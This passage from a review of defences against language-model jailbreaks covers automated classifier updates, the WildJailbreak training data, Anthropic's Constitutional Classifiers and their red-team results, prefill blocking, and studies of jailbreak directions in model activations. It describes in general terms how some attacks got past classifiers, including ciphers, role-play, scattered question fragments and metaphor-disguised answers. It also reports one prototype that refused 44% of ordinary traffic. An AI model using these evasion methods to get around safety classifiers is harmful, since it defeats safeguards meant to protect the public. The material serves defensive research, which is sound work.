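Later systems make this kind of patching routine. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) detects prompts that differ from a classifier's training data and updates the classifier on them. Across several waves of new attacks, the classifier reached its best performance after a median of 2 update steps, though one wave took 38.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, point out that such a system may miss harmful prompts that look ordinary. They describe a production system at the security company Sangfor, where staff collect at least 30 examples of a new jailbreak technique and a language model turns them into rewriting rules. For a technique that puts requests into classical Chinese, the rules cover old vocabulary, particles and sentence structure. The system applies a selection of rules, o₁ to oₖ, to a plain request s:

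x = (oₖ ∘ … ∘ o₁)(s)

The result, x, is a training prompt that uses the technique. The plain requests cover ten categories of harm so that the classifier doesn't learn to associate the technique with only one subject.

The system also applies the rules to harmless requests, a step with no equivalent in *Rapid Response*. This is meant to teach the classifier that classical Chinese isn't dangerous in itself, so that the update patches the technique without blocking everyone who writes in the same style, as a broad filter might.

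An update takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over. Some of these threats were new subjects, such as help with gambling, rather than new techniques. Sangfor also sells the classifier and decides when a threat counts as closed, so the figure doesn't measure how well attackers did after they noticed the update.

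The system still needs examples of each new technique. Piet and colleagues' detector could retrain itself without human labels, but only because most new jailbreaks resembled old ones.

### Safety training on real users' tactics

Developers can also train the model itself to refuse a wider range of jailbreaks. *WildTeaming at Scale* collected training material from people who had not been asked to attack anything. GPT-4 identified about 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics in 16,854 prompts from two public chat logs, and these fell into about 5,700 distinct groups. The prompts contained 6.3 tactics on average, compared with only about 2 for requests from three public safety-training datasets. Training on those datasets would therefore give a model few examples of the combinations that people use.

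The project then had a language model combine these tactics into new prompts. On GPT-4, the method found at least one working prompt for about 80% of requests, roughly the same as PAIR, but it more often found several clearly different working prompts for the same request. A developer who blocks the first successful prompt may therefore leave many others working that use different tactics.

The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 prompts with answers. Two of its four categories are harmful requests, written plainly or as jailbreaks. The other two are harmless requests that resemble them, including ones that use jailbreak tactics for an innocent purpose. A model trained on all four has to learn to recognize what the user wants, because an alarming word or an elaborate role-play scene isn't enough to identify a harmful request.

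Training on plain requests alone improved resistance to jailbreaks, and training on jailbreaks alone improved responses to plain requests, but combining them worked best. Adding more of this data gradually made the models safer without reducing their general abilities. This suggests that safety training can generalise beyond particular prompts, but it is weaker evidence of lasting protection, because the tactics came from existing logs and attackers could later invent others.

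### Judging the answer

A developer can also focus less on the trick and more on the forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model uses a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, to write harmless and harmful questions and answers. Anthropic trains an input classifier and an output classifier on these examples. The output classifier reads the protected model's answer as it is written and can stop it partway through.

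An output classifier can therefore stop attacks such as Crescendo and Skeleton Key without recognising the technique. Anthropic's training nevertheless covered techniques as well as content. It translated and paraphrased the training prompts and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. It also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code that would make the answer unintelligible without the question.

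Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype, meaning one strategy that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Many-shot jailbreaking did not appear among the successful strategies. The most successful participants mainly exploited the grading, either by rewording questions until they seemed harmless or by getting very long answers. The prototype was impractical, though, because it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website.

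A later version that covered only chemical weapons refused far fewer harmless requests. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The effect was more noticeable on chemistry questions. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Sharma and colleagues tested this version on jailbreaks that used transformations they had kept out of its training, including some entirely new attacks. The success rate fell from 86% with safety training alone to under 5% with the classifiers, so R was close to 20. This is stronger evidence of a general patch than the altered versions in *Rapid Response*, because the classifiers had not been trained on an example of every attack. But these prompts were also fixed, so the attackers could not adapt them to the classifiers.

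Old techniques could still contribute to a successful attack on a new defence in a public demonstration that Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes. Over a week in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The most successful strategies included ciphers, role-play and replacing dangerous terms with innocent ones. Wei and colleagues had already tested role-play and encoding in 2023.

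The demonstration made some things easier for attackers. They learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, although in normal use it could have updated them after the first success.

### What the next version fixed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two general weaknesses that Anthropic found in further tests. An attacker could scatter pieces of a question through a harmless text and have the model reassemble them. An attacker could also have the model disguise its answer, for instance with metaphors. The output classifier received only the answer, so it could not determine what the metaphors stood for.

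Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question. It then put a check that uses less compute in front. In the final version, this check is a probe that reads Claude's internal activations during every conversation and sends suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The probes that Wang and colleagues tested had mainly learned how harmful requests were phrased. Anthropic's probe, however, did nearly as well as a separate classifier on jailbreaks from people whose prompts were kept out of training, though it flagged harmless science questions more often.

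Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Prompts sent by testers | High-risk jailbreaks found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
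| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final version had the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks per prompt and cost 3.5% as much to run as the separate classifiers. The security improvement is less certain than the saving. If the final version had been as vulnerable as the first, testers would have found an average of about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 prompts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

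No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final version. Testers in the reward programme had not found one for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* therefore describes the final version as having no universal jailbreak "yet discovered".

Even when an attack gets through, the defence can make the answer less useful. Two attacks that broke up the question and disguised the answer reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. Neither an attack success rate nor R fully captures this loss unless the judge also measures how good the answers are. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

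The classifiers also cover only a small range of subjects, so they can block much of what a technique could obtain in one field but leave the technique usable in others. For example, a classifier for weapons might stop a Crescendo conversation about a nerve agent but allow one about a phishing email.

### Removing the feature an attack needs

Sockpuppeting, which makes the model seem to have agreed already, depends on a feature that lets developers write the first words of the model's answer, for example to make it use a certain data format. Some services offer this feature, and a provider can switch it off. According to earlier research cited by Do, safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, which would explain why controlling them is so useful to an attacker.

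For three of the models in Do's tests, the service rejected requests that included such opening words, so none of the 420 attempts on each model reached it. The services check the last message's stated author, so rewording the message makes no difference. OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock service block these requests, and Anthropic removed the feature with Claude 4.6.

This patch protects a model only when the service running it applies the check. Bedrock completely blocked the attack on Llama 3.1 8B, but Do reports a 77% success rate on the same model in the research that introduced sockpuppeting. Anyone can download that model and run it without the check, and several common programs for running models accept opening words by default.

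Do writes that the block has no effect on normal use, but developers did use the blocked feature to control the format of answers. Anthropic offers them alternatives, such as a setting for structured output, so removing the feature probably causes users little inconvenience. Deleting earlier messages to stop Crescendo would be more disruptive, since ordinary conversations depend on them.

The block also applies only to a narrowly defined technique. A user can still send an ordinary message asking the model to begin its answer with a phrase of agreement, as Wei and colleagues did in 2023. The interface change doesn't remove the tendency that both attacks exploit.

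### Shared and separate mechanisms inside the model

A patch could also stop undisclosed techniques without judging the answer only if it acted on something many jailbreaks share. Two studies of model internals reach different conclusions about whether such a mechanism exists.

Ball and colleagues compared a model's activations for the same request with and without a jailbreak. For each type of jailbreak, they averaged the difference over n requests:

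v = (1/n) Σ (activation with jailbreak − activation without)

The result v is a direction in which that type of jailbreak moves the model's internal state. The directions for different types were fairly similar, with average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66 (1 means identical directions). The researchers then subtracted one type's direction while the model answered prompts of various types that had all previously succeeded. On four older models, the average success rate fell from 100% to between 0.1% and 4.5%. Subtracting a random direction reduced it only to between 57% and 71%.

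Part of the shared effect seems to be that jailbreaks make a request look less harmful to the model. When Ball and colleagues removed this harmfulness component from the directions, the correction became much weaker on three of the four models, where 30% to 48% of the jailbreaks succeeded again. Removing it made little difference on the fourth, MPT 7B. How much a jailbreak reduced apparent harmfulness also didn't closely match its success rate, so this reduction can't be the whole explanation.

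Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict from a model's activations which prompts would succeed. On attacks included in their training data, the probes were right at least 70% of the time on all five models and more than 80% on three. They then left one attack out of the training data and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy was 41% to 64% on four of the models and 74% to 79% on Ministral 8B, which had no specific safety training. Guessing would give about 50%.

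Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit distinct features, though they don't rule out a universal feature that their probes couldn't detect. The probes may also have failed partly because success rates differed greatly between attacks. A probe could rank a new attack's prompts correctly but still misclassify many of them if it had learned the wrong cut-off.

The two results are compatible because the researchers asked different questions. Ball and colleagues looked for what successful jailbreaks have in common, whereas Kirch and colleagues looked for what separates successful jailbreaks from failed ones. Different attacks could all make a request seem less harmful, even if the details that determine whether a particular prompt succeeds vary from one attack to another.

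Ball and colleagues' result suggests that a correction inside the model could stop techniques it wasn't designed for. But their correction lowered scores on a general knowledge test by up to 2.8 percentage points on three of the four older models and by 16 points on the fourth, Qwen 14B, where it had worked best against jailbreaks. They also left out multi-turn attacks and two common encodings, so the correction may not work against Crescendo or ciphers.

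Kirch and colleagues' result suggests that a detector needs examples of each new technique, as Sangfor's system does. Researchers could test this directly with Peng and colleagues' benchmark by training the classifier on five of the six attacks and testing it on the sixth. In the published experiment, the classifier was given at least one example of every attack it was tested on, except many-shot jailbreaking on GPT-4o, which had never worked on that model and which the researchers left out.
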